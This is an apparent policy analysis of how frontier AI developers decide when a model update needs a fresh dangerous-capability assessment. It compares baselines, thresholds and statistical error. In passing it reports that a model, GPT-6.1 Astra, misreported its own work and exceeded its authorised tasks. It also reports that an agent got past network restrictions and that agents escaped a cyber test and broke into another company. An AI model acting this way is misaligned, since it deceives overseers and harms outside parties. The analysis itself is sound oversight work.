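4. They write a Capabilities Report for the group, with the scores and anything that affects how to read them, such as software crashes during the test.
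5. Because 44% is below the threshold, the group may conclude that the model isn't High and recommend no further action. It may also ask for a deep dive, since the score has risen by 14 points and is close to the line.
6. In the deep dive, professional hackers with better tools get much more out of the model, and the group concludes that it has reached High. OpenAI then needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before it can release the update.

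The threshold stays at 50% however many updates follow. If the next update scores 48% and the one after it 52%, the second crosses the threshold even though each gain is small. This is an advantage over Anthropic's moving baseline, but it depends on staff continuing past step 1. If they stop there, the framework doesn't require them to run the test, and nobody will know that the score is 44%.

The outcome also depends heavily on who follows the procedure. In the example, two careful groups could both follow it correctly and reach opposite results at step 5, with one releasing the update and the other finding that it needs stronger safeguards.

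### Treating models as dangerous before the proof

OpenAI can avoid some of these judgments by preparing early. Version 2 of the framework commits it to start work on safeguards if a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before it formally finds that the model has. The company adopted this approach more widely in December 2025. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*, reported that it was assuming new models could pose a High risk and planning layered safeguards, with an emphasis on cybersecurity.

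This approach helps with minor updates because missing a small capability gain in a point release does less harm if the line of models already has High safeguards. It also means OpenAI doesn't have to prove that a model is below the threshold, which gets harder as models improve. Anthropic had this difficulty with Opus 4.6.

Even under this assumption, OpenAI still needs tests because there is a higher threshold. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. An update can make a model much more capable without moving it from High to Critical, and version 2 has no intermediate rating to record the gain.

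OpenAI went from planning for High cyber capability to being unable to rule out Critical in just under eight months. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, an upcoming model, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days. After more evaluations, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached Critical.

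Without waiting for that confirmation, OpenAI began monitoring all uses of Astra with tools in August and required its strictest security for work with the model. Astra was a new generation, clearly not a minor update. But OpenAI applied the security requirement to "Astra models" as a group, so later point releases should inherit it without anyone having to prove that they are dangerous. For updates to a model this capable, that is much safer than letting them inherit an exemption.

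### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, a point release in the same line, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September it said that it had shelved the release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more of what OpenAI calls deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests, GPT-6.1 Astra misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

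The update was better in other respects. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes a model that was more capable at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's phrase for stopping before the work is done. The improvement and the regression may well be related. An agent that keeps going past obstacles will finish more tasks, but some obstacles are limits that the user wants it to respect. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes turned to external tools or services even when doing so could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to find the right balance.

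OpenAI's reported decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a small version step isn't good evidence of a small change in risk. It also shows the limits of a trigger based on capability, because OpenAI held the model back for its behaviour rather than its capabilities. A trigger based on compute might have been even less helpful. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. This suggests OpenAI thinks post-training can fix the problem, though it was still looking for the cause.

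It isn't clear whether the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to shelve the release. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and communicating with the user, but the press accounts don't connect that bar to the framework. A connection is plausible, because Version 2 requires safeguards against misaligned models in some cases. To show that these safeguards work, OpenAI may rely on evidence that a model follows instructions and shows very few signs of deception. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on both. If the Safeguards Report for GPT-6 Astra relied on that kind of evidence, OpenAI could not simply apply that report to the new version.

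The framework would be much less helpful if the same regression occurred in a model well below High. Unless OpenAI counted the update as a new frontier model, the framework would cover it only if OpenAI found a significant increase in capability or a significant change in deployment conditions. A model that became less honest without becoming more capable wouldn't qualify on either ground. OpenAI might still catch the problem in its ordinary safety tests, but self-certification under the framework wouldn't require it to check.

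OpenAI deserves credit for testing a point release for these faults and for giving up a planned launch when it found them. However, it made the decision under unusual pressure and may have been stricter than it would be otherwise. An agent had recently got past its network restrictions, and OpenAI had paused tool use by its most capable models in response. It was also still dealing with a July incident in which its agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The press accounts contain no test scores, so outsiders can't judge how large the regression was or whether OpenAI has released models with similar faults.

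### The rewrite announced in August 2026

By then OpenAI had already said that it would change the framework. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company needed a broader approach to match the progress of its upcoming models. It promised to "evolve" the framework to bring together monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023, although the rules on covered deployments date from 2025. OpenAI gave no publication date for the revised framework, and the announcement doesn't discuss minor updates.

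OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by late November 2026. Readers could mistake other OpenAI documents for it, such as the *Frontier Governance Framework* or the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October.

The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before any model reached it. Astra reached Critical on 1 September, apparently without a new version in place. OpenAI had not promised an update, and it described stronger safeguards for Astra in its announcement. But it has had to work out its approach to its most dangerous models in blog posts, which makes it harder for outsiders to know which rules are binding.

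OpenAI's practice has since changed. In August, it said that it now required its new monitoring system for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models "of Sol capability or higher", meaning at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a good way to handle updates, because OpenAI has to monitor every model above that threshold, however little it differs from the last version. The drawback is that monitoring takes extra computing, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of the computing used for the activity it monitors. That is a lot to add for every small model, which helps explain why a company would want a minimum capability level.

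In November, OpenAI described a further change. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

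If every retrained version has to start again at the research stage, even a minor update would get two reviews before release, and OpenAI would have much less need to decide whether the update was significant. But giving a public model a new tool or more time to think doesn't move it to a new stage, so OpenAI may still have to decide whether the existing reports reasonably apply.

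## How Google DeepMind tests for a material change in capability

Google DeepMind runs a full test of dangerous capabilities, which it calls a critical capability assessment, before it first releases a new model. It repeats the test for a later version only if that version is materially more capable and the company believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. It measures the gain from the last fully tested version, so small improvements add up, which they no longer do under Anthropic's off-cycle rule. But since April 2026, Google DeepMind has had more freedom to predict the result of a full test instead of running one.

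### From fixed intervals to judgment

In version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind said it was aiming to evaluate its models at every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It estimated that a 6x increase corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. OpenAI was then promising tests at every doubling, a much shorter interval. Google DeepMind's three-month interval matched Anthropic's.

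Google DeepMind also used these intervals to design its "early warning evaluations", which measure how close a model is to a Critical Capability Level (CCL), the company's name for a capability threshold. It planned to set a warning score that a model would reach before the CCL, with a margin of 6x in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning. A model below that score could then go untested until the next round. Anthropic abandoned a margin of the same size five months later.

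Google DeepMind may never have followed this schedule. It hoped to implement version 1.0 by early 2025, and on 4 February 2025 it published version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which has no numerical intervals. In version 2.0, the company said it intended to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly", as well as any that could indicate an "exceptional increase" in capabilities. "Exceptional" is a high bar and "regularly" is vague, but regular tests would take place even if nobody had noticed a gain.

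The company replaced both words in September 2025. Under version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind would assess the risks of a new frontier model before its first external deployment, and again for any later version with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". This was the strictest wording so far, because any material gain was enough to require an assessment. But the duty ended once the company retired the model or deployed a more capable one, so it might not cover an update to a smaller model.

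| Version | Published | What calls for a new assessment of a released model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2024 | 6x in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress (an aim) |
| 2.0 | February 2025 | Regular tests, or a possible exceptional increase in capabilities |
| 3.0 | September 2025 | Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | The same kind of gain, if the company also believes it could materially undermine the case that the risks are acceptable |

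Version 3.1 still appears to be current. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (September 2026) describes it as the company's latest framework.

### The procedure in version 3.1

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which mark risks of significant but not severe harm. There is one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and one for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to evade basic oversight and to understand the setting it runs in. An update goes through these steps:

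1. Staff decide whether they have a new model or a new version of an existing one. Versions belong to the same model if their base capabilities "stem primarily from the same foundational training run". A new model gets a critical capability assessment before its first external deployment.
2. For a new version, staff carry out a material capability change assessment, typically on several checkpoints when a post-training run ends. They consider the version's provenance (where it came from), its size, its modality (whether it handles text, images, audio and so on) and its scores on general benchmarks. They compare it with the last checkpoint that had a critical capability assessment.
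3. If they find a meaningful gain, they consider whether it could materially undermine the case that the model's risks are acceptable. They may run lighter early warning evaluations, including automated benchmarks, to confirm that the version is still below every TCL and CCL.
4. If the gain could undermine that case, the version gets its own critical capability assessment. Staff run the full early warning evaluations, with tools and computing power suited to each threat, and may also draw on expert judgment and external evaluations.

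Google DeepMind defines a model by its training run, so a release's marketing name does not determine whether it counts as a new model. OpenAI's framework has no comparable definition. Google DeepMind's definition is less helpful for distilled models, because a small model trained on a larger one's outputs may have had its own foundational run but still get much of its ability from the larger model.

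The information in step 2 is easy to collect but is a fairly weak indicator of danger. Size, for example, doesn't measure what a model gained from reinforcement learning. The lighter tests in step 3 are much more informative, but they are optional, so staff could clear an update without running any test of dangerous capability. OpenAI requires such tests for every update that its framework covers.

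The change assessment is also prompted only by the end of a post-training run, so it would not be prompted if Google gave an existing version the ability to control a user's computer. Google DeepMind tries to deal with this in advance by testing models with the kinds of tools that developers are likely to build around them, but this works only for tools the company can foresee. OpenAI's provision on deployment conditions would be more likely to catch such a change.

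Google DeepMind may also apply the change assessment to models that aren't on its frontier. This helps when a mid-range model improves quickly, but the company hasn't committed to doing so.

### What the April 2026 change lets through

Suppose a new version of a model is much better at finding software flaws than the last one the company fully tested. Version 3.0 of the framework required a further risk assessment in that case. Under version 3.1, staff can run a short automated test, find that the model is still below the cyber CCL, and conclude that the case for accepting its risks still holds. They don't have to bring in experts, who might get the model to perform much better than it did in the test.

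There is a decent argument for the change. Read literally, the old wording would have required a full assessment of almost every release in 2026, since almost every one was materially better than its predecessor at something. In a full assessment, specialists try to extract weapons information from the model and researchers study whether it can change people's beliefs. Repeating this for a model far below every threshold would take staff away from more urgent work.

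But Google DeepMind now has to predict the test's result before deciding whether to run it. Its example of a gain that could undermine the case is a new version reaching a CCL that its predecessor hadn't reached. If staff take that example as their standard, they need to know how close the model is to the CCL, and only the full assessment measures this properly. The company could fix this simply by saying that it will run the lighter tests whenever it finds a material gain.

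The change also affects the warning scores, which Google DeepMind now calls alert thresholds. They are meant to show that a model may reach a critical capability level before its next critical capability assessment. Version 1.0 stated the interval between assessments. Under version 3.1, the next assessment happens when the company judges that a capability gain matters, so it can't work out in advance how large its safety margin needs to be.

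Like OpenAI's rule, version 3.1 can miss an update that makes a model riskier but not more capable, for example by weakening the safeguards of a model that has reached a CCL. This matters little so far, since Google DeepMind has reported no Gemini model at a CCL. Still, Gemini 3.8 Flash did 5.4 percentage points worse than Gemini 3.7 Flash on an automated test of content safety across languages. Google DeepMind said its reviewers found such losses to be overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious.

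Google DeepMind disclosed little about the change to its trigger. In its list of changes for version 3.1, it said that it had included more detail on its risk management process. Its announcement, a note added to the Google DeepMind (2025) post on version 3.0, led with the new tracked levels. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* likewise identified the tracked levels and a higher security standard as the two main changes. The trigger's new wording closely resembles language in the European Union's code of practice and may have come from there. Google DeepMind also improved the framework by removing the rule that a model's updates stop needing assessment once a more capable model is out, but it did not list this change.

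### Releases to trusted testers

Google DeepMind can skip the critical capability assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as giving a model to a small number of trusted testers. An internal governance body must first determine that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a TCL or CCL. For a CCL, this determination includes a safety case.

This exemption has merit because the company must assume the worst about the model's abilities instead of guessing at them. If a model would be safe with twenty vetted testers even if it had dangerous skills, measuring those skills first adds little. Outside testers can also find problems before a wide release.

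The exemption's limits are less clear. The company defines low-risk deployments as small-scale, private releases restricted to particular groups or organisations, but sets no maximum number of users. The exemption also appears only in a footnote to the rule on a model's "first external deployment". If a model has already been released to testers, its general release is no longer its first external deployment. On a literal reading, the rule for later versions would then apply, with no earlier assessment of that model to compare against. Google DeepMind almost certainly intends to run a full assessment before a general release, but the footnote doesn't make that explicit.

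Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber is a plausible candidate for the exemption. Android Authority reported that Google limits access to members of its Fairwind Program. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* claims that the model produced 2.6 times more correct patches for flaws in Chrome than the best commercial models, and credits it with helping to find, in under two hours, a critical vulnerability of a kind that usually takes months to discover. Google DeepMind's index of safety documents, *Model cards*, had no separate entry for the Cyber model in late November 2026. If Google DeepMind treats the Fairwind Program as a low-risk deployment, it could have released this model without a full assessment. That might be reasonable, but it would depend entirely on how well Google controls access.

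### How Google DeepMind applied the rule to Gemini

Readers can follow Google's decisions on the main Gemini 3 models through its model cards. Pro is the larger line, and Flash is the cheaper, faster one. Each date is when Google DeepMind published or last updated the card.

| Model | Date of card | Basis for the conclusion on severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Its own full assessment |
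| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro's assessment |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | Its own full assessment |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro's assessment, plus cyber tests |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro's assessment, plus cyber tests |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | Its own full assessment |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash's assessment |

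Google DeepMind gave two of the point releases full assessments, so it doesn't treat a small version number as proof of a small change. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released under version 3.0 of the company's safety framework, more than doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on a test of abstract reasoning, from 31.1% to 77.1%. *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the company ran most of the assessment in Deep Think mode, which gives the model longer to reason. This is the right way to avoid the doubt that surrounded OpenAI's o3-pro. Google DeepMind tested cyber skills with and without Deep Think, and found that the model did considerably worse with it after accounting for the cost of the extra computing.

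The company also explained in this card why it can leave later models untested. If a model is below the alert threshold for a CCL, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests won't reach that CCL. It said it tests "at a fixed cadence" and whenever it detects a significant jump. Neither version 3.0 nor version 3.1 of the framework gives a cadence, and the cards make one hard to infer, since the full assessments in the table appeared about three and then six months apart. If Google DeepMind has a schedule, publishing it would add a safeguard that version 3.1 lacks.

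#### Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (May 2026) compared the new model with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the company called its most generally capable model. Gemini 3.5 Flash was better at many agentic tasks, such as financial analysis (57.9% against 43.0%), but worse at academic reasoning (40.2% against 44.4%). The company concluded that the new model showed no material increase in performance with respect to frontier safety, which is defensible given the mixed results.

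The same conclusion is harder to accept for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) reports that the model beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on every performance benchmark listed. It scored 49% against 12% on long software engineering tasks, and 63.9% against 42.6% on MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering. Google DeepMind acknowledged that the model "excels at agents and coding", but said it had no material increase in the domains that its framework covers, which include machine-learning research.

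The company was probably still right about the risk. Its CCLs in this domain require a model to have substantially accelerated AI development, or to be able to fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI. Doing better at engineering exercises is far short of either. The stronger Gemini 3.7 Flash was later found to be below the alert threshold for both levels. Google DeepMind could have said that the gain was material but didn't threaten its case for accepting the risk, which is reasoning that version 3.1 allows. Instead it said there was no material gain, which its own benchmark results make hard to believe.

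Comparing both models with Gemini 3.1 Pro was a good choice, because comparing Gemini 3.6 Flash with Gemini 3.5 Flash would have shown a gain of 14 points on MLE-Bench instead of 21. But Gemini 3.6 Flash came out five months after the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a new round of tests would probably have been due by then under the three-month interval in version 1.0.

Google DeepMind assessed the baseline model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in February, before it created the TCL for CBRN weapons in April. The February results therefore couldn't directly show that the two Flash models were below the new level, and the company reported on both models only in terms of CCLs. This is less of a problem for the stealth TCL, because the company had tested Gemini 3.1 Pro against an earlier level with a very similar definition.

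#### Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash

Three weeks after Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google DeepMind gave the next Flash model a full assessment and its own framework report. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (May 2025) had promised a detailed technical report only once per model family, so a separate safety report for a point release was a welcome step.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model was below every TCL and CCL but had reached the alert thresholds for cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. In tests by biology and weapons specialists, the model gave a modest advantage over searching the web, and some specialists got accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios. The company judged that the model fell short of the CCL because the average scores were modest and the specialists had to steer it to get certain details.

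Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the CBRN alert threshold in February. Google DeepMind says it improved the core reasoning of Gemini 3.7 Flash, so the whole gain may have come with that release. But Gemini 3.5 Flash or 3.6 Flash could have reached the threshold first, and the extra tests the company reported for them covered only cyber. In that case, it would have gone up to three months without the signal to prepare a response. The danger was limited, since even Gemini 3.7 Flash was below the CCL and Google DeepMind had strengthened its CBRN safeguards for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The tests may also have changed between February and August. Still, a company could realistically miss a warning this way under a rule that lets it skip full tests.

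It is also odd that Gemini 3.7 Flash set off the alert for the CBRN CCL while remaining below the TCL, which is meant to be lower than the CCL. The alert threshold may be far enough below the CCL that it is below the TCL too. But Google DeepMind says it sets alert thresholds only "marginally" earlier than its CCLs, so readers can't easily tell how the levels relate.

Gemini 3.8 Flash followed 20 days later. Android Authority counted it as Google's third Flash release in six weeks. Google DeepMind compared it with Gemini 3.7 Flash, found no material increase in capability in the framework's domains, and said it was confident that the new model was "also unlikely" to reach any TCL or CCL. This decision is much easier to defend than the July one because the baseline was recent and thorough.

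Google DeepMind's argument for leaving later models untested applies when the baseline is below the alert threshold, but Gemini 3.7 Flash was at or above it for both cyber and CBRN. When this happened in cyber in May and July, the company ran extra tests and reported that the new model was still below the CCL. In September, it referred to its "assessments" without naming any extra tests in either domain. It may have run them, as version 3.1 allows. If it did, a sentence reporting the results would have given readers a much better reason to trust its decision.

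## Measuring whether an update is minor

To decide whether an update is minor, a developer chooses a baseline, what to measure, how large a gain counts, and how to allow for error. Each choice can change the answer even if the model stays the same. The baseline made Google DeepMind's decision on Gemini 3.8 Flash fairly easy to defend.

### Small gains and the baseline

Suppose a developer has promised a full assessment after a 4x increase in effective compute, as Anthropic did under version 2 of its policy. It then releases four updates, each of which increases effective compute 1.5x.

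| Update | Gain over the previous release | Gain over the last fully tested model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x | 1.5x |
| 2 | 1.5x | 2.25x |
| 3 | 1.5x | 3.4x |
| 4 | 1.5x | 5.1x |

The gains multiply, so the fourth update is about 5.1 times ahead of the last model the developer fully tested, well past the trigger. But like the others, it is only a 1.5x gain over the release just before it. If the developer always compares with the previous release, even a fiftieth update of this size wouldn't need an assessment.

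A fixed baseline also limits how much change a developer can leave unexamined, because any model 4x or more beyond the last one examined must itself be examined before release. If the baseline moves with each release, the limit applies only to each step, and four updates that each fall just short of 4x could compound to nearly 256x. Four point releases are unlikely to produce that large an increase, but the rule would allow it.

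Google DeepMind's rule is better here because it measures from the last fully tested checkpoint. The fourth update would count as a 5.1x gain, although staff would still have to judge whether that was material. Under the off-cycle rule in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the fourth update would count as a 1.5x gain if Anthropic had published a system card analysing the relevant risks with each release.

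Anthropic also limits the build-up by time, through its regular Risk Reports. At the 9x yearly gain in Anthropic's example, six months would bring a 3x gain. At double that pace, six months would bring a 9x gain, and a model would pass the old 4x trigger in under four months. These figures are only an example, but a time limit, unlike a limit on the gain, allows more build-up as progress speeds up. Version 2 of the policy had both kinds of limit.

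Keeping an old baseline has drawbacks. Tests that separated two models when the baseline was new may be too easy for both a year later, and the developer then has to run harder tests on a model it may have retired. Engineers also find it more useful to know what changed last month than that the model is far better than last year's. But a developer can make both comparisons and use the older baseline to decide whether a full assessment is due.

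### The GPT-5 series on the Epoch index

Four OpenAI releases show the effect on real scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve showing the score it expects from a model at each point on the scale. This lets it compare models over periods long enough for individual benchmarks to max out. Epoch AI scored the four models as follows:

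| Model | Released | Index score | Gain over the previous model | Gain over GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.8 | – | – |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 155.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.2 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.6 | 2.4 | 4.8 |

The step from o3 to GPT-5, which brought a new whole version number, was 2.9 points. Each of the three steps in the table is smaller, but together they come to 4.8 points. If a developer set its cut-off at 2.9 points, GPT-5.5 would need a full assessment when measured from GPT-5.2, but none of the three updates would when each was measured from the model before it.

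This example only illustrates the arithmetic and doesn't show that OpenAI left any of these models unassessed. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model it plans to release, however small the gain, and doesn't use Epoch's index.

Some of the steps between models may not be real. Epoch's 95% interval is about 153.7 to 163.8 for GPT-5.4 and 156.4 to 165.9 for GPT-5.5, so the two mostly overlap. The difference could still be real, since some sources of error probably affect both models alike, but the overlap is a reason for caution about a gain of 2.4 points. Scores also change when Epoch re-estimates the index. A later edition put GPT-5.3 Codex at 156.2 instead of 155.9, a revision as large as the step from that model to GPT-5.4. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1 in that edition and 154.0 in another. A developer that used an index like this for its trigger would have to say which edition counted.

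The developer would also have to say which variant of the earlier model was the baseline. Epoch scored GPT-5.4 Pro, released on the same day as GPT-5.4, at 158.6. GPT-5.5, released seven weeks later, scored almost the same. After allowing for the difference between editions, GPT-5.5 scored about 2.4 points higher than GPT-5.4 and roughly the same as GPT-5.4 Pro.

Epoch scored o3-pro at 147.5 on its index and o3 at 147.1, a difference well inside the margin of error, so OpenAI had good grounds for treating the two as equivalent in general ability. But the index can't show whether o3-pro's extra thinking time helped with anything dangerous.

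The Decoder reported that the lead on the index had changed 17 times since February 2024, that leaders stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks, and that the jumps had become faster but smaller. As the jumps shrink, comparing each model only with the last one misses more of the cumulative progress.

### Error in the comparison

Suppose a developer gives the old and new versions of a model 50 pass-or-fail hacking tasks. The old version passes 20 (40%) and the new one 25 (50%). If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

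√(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 50 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.099

Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin, about 19 points either way, so the new version may be anywhere from 9 points worse to 29 points better. To bring the margin down to 10 points, the developer would need about 190 tasks for each version. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 10-point gain, it would need nearly 400 for each version.

Testing both versions on the same 50 tasks helps because the developer can see which results changed. Suppose both versions pass the same 18 tasks, only the old one passes another 2, and only the new one passes another 7. The margin of error falls to about 11 points, which is still wider than the 10-point gain. Running each task several times removes some of the luck, but 50 tasks remain a small sample of everything a hacker might try.

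A developer could easily misread "no statistically significant gain" as "no gain". If the new version really is 10 points better, a comparison using two independent sets of 50 tasks would show a significant gain only about one time in six. A weak test therefore makes it easier to call an update minor, which gives the developer little reason to build a stronger test.

A fixed baseline also helps reveal gains that are too small to detect reliably one update at a time. Suppose the true score rises by 10 points with each of three updates, from 40% to 70%. Comparing each update with the previous release has roughly a one-in-six chance of showing a significant gain, while comparing the third update with the original has a nearly 90% chance. This works only if someone still has the original scores.

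The same problem affects a single score compared with a fixed threshold, as in OpenAI's framework. If a model scores 44% on 50 tasks and the threshold is 50%, its true pass rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 58%.

A more cautious developer could call an update minor only if the largest gain consistent with the results was below the cut-off. In the example with independent results, the developer would treat the 10-point rise as a possible 29-point rise. Greater uncertainty would then make it harder to call an update minor, which would give the developer a good reason to run more tasks. The three companies' frameworks don't appear to require this for ordinary sampling error.

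Such caution would produce false alarms. If a developer runs 20 independent tests on an update that changed nothing, and flags any result that luck would produce 5% of the time, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A sensible response to an alarm is to rerun that test with more tasks before starting a full assessment, which takes far more work. The developer should set the size of the rerun in advance, so that it can't keep testing until the alarm goes away.

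### Gains that a general benchmark misses

More tasks don't help if they measure the wrong thing. A general benchmark can miss a gain in one dangerous skill for several reasons.

An index can dilute a large gain on a single test. If an index weighted 20 tests equally, a 30-point gain on one would raise the total by only 1.5 points, provided the other scores stayed the same. Epoch's index uses a more sophisticated method than averaging, but a model that improved at only one thing should still move little on it. A benchmark also can't record much further gain once a model is close to the maximum score, and some dangerous skills may not be in the index.

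Long tasks also magnify small improvements. If a model must get all ten steps of a cyberattack right and succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it completes the attack about 11% of the time. At 90% per step, it completes the attack about 35% of the time. A benchmark of short questions might record a 10-point improvement while the rate of successful attacks more than tripled. Real attackers can retry failed steps, so the effect may be weaker in practice. Still, Anthropic's August Risk Report lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

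A new model can do better than an earlier one on some tests and worse on others. Gemini 3.5 Flash was better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at financial analysis but worse at academic reasoning, so whether it counted as an improvement depended on the test. These are ordinary skills, and the results don't prove that a dangerous one changed independently of the others.

A general index can also overstate progress. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR worked with the company's internal data for nearly three months and measured the pace of improvement with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify and might exaggerate the real improvement. A developer can't simply correct for the gap between an index and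 real ability, because it doesn't know in advance whether the index will overstate or understate progress.

The obvious remedy is to measure the dangerous skill directly, as OpenAI does for every model that its framework covers. But direct tests are usually smaller than general benchmarks, because experts have to write the tasks and sometimes mark the answers, and smaller tests give noisier results. Developers therefore often have to choose between a precise general benchmark and a noisy test of the skill itself. For severe risks the direct test is usually the better choice, as long as the developer doesn't treat an inconclusive result as evidence of safety.

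### Fixed triggers or judgment

The remaining choice is the cut-off. All three companies began with numbers and have since replaced them with words such as "significantly" or "material".

The main argument for numbers is that a company commits to them before it knows which release they will delay. The staff who judge an update know when the launch is and how much work has gone into it, and a word like "significantly" lets that knowledge influence them even if they act in good faith. With a number, they would have to break the rule or change it in public. Numbers also let a company work out its safety margins in advance.

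A numerical threshold also lets outsiders dispute a company's judgment. If they can see the data, they can argue about whether a gain exceeded 4x, but nobody outside Anthropic can show that an update was "significantly more capable" in the sense the company had in mind. Regulators seem to find this persuasive. The European code of practice, which METR quotes in its comparison of frameworks, calls for "measurable" risk tiers. That requirement concerns risk levels, not triggers for reassessment, but the same reasoning applies.

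The best argument for expert judgment over a fixed trigger is that a sensible threshold would vary from model to model. A 4x gain may be harmless in a model far below every dangerous level, while a 1.3x gain may matter a great deal in a model just below one. An expert can consider that distance, along with what the developer changed and why. A fixed 4x trigger also gives staff a reason to stop looking at 3.9x, and a company under pressure could plan its releases to stay just below it.

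When Anthropic gave up prespecified evaluations in 2024, it said that predefined tests might miss emerging risks or be overly conservative, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. Microsoft similarly says its qualitative capability thresholds offer flexibility while understanding of these risks is still developing. These concerns are serious. Effective compute, for example, was a poor guide to gains from post-training, so a company that kept using it for consistency would have measured less and less of what mattered.

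A numerical threshold can also leave much of the judgment in place, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research does. To decide whether the pace of progress has doubled, Anthropic has to compare it both with the rate it would expect and with the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July, when it admitted that the underlying idea had "proven difficult to operationalize".

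METR estimated that the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The interval includes 2, so the measurement couldn't settle whether the pace had doubled. METR's figure was higher than the 1.7x in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from a single jump when Mythos arrived. METR also warned that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

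The number didn't produce agreement on the evidence, but it was still useful because both sides could disagree about something definite. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and said publicly that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. She could hardly have been so specific if the threshold had consisted only of the word "significant". According to Zinner, Anthropic had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold before it announced in November that it had met it.

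Insiders' impressions can differ greatly from measurements. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, partly because a company doesn't necessarily speed up as much as its individual employees do. Unless a framework requires staff to test a model's abilities, their judgment of those abilities can rest on similar impressions.

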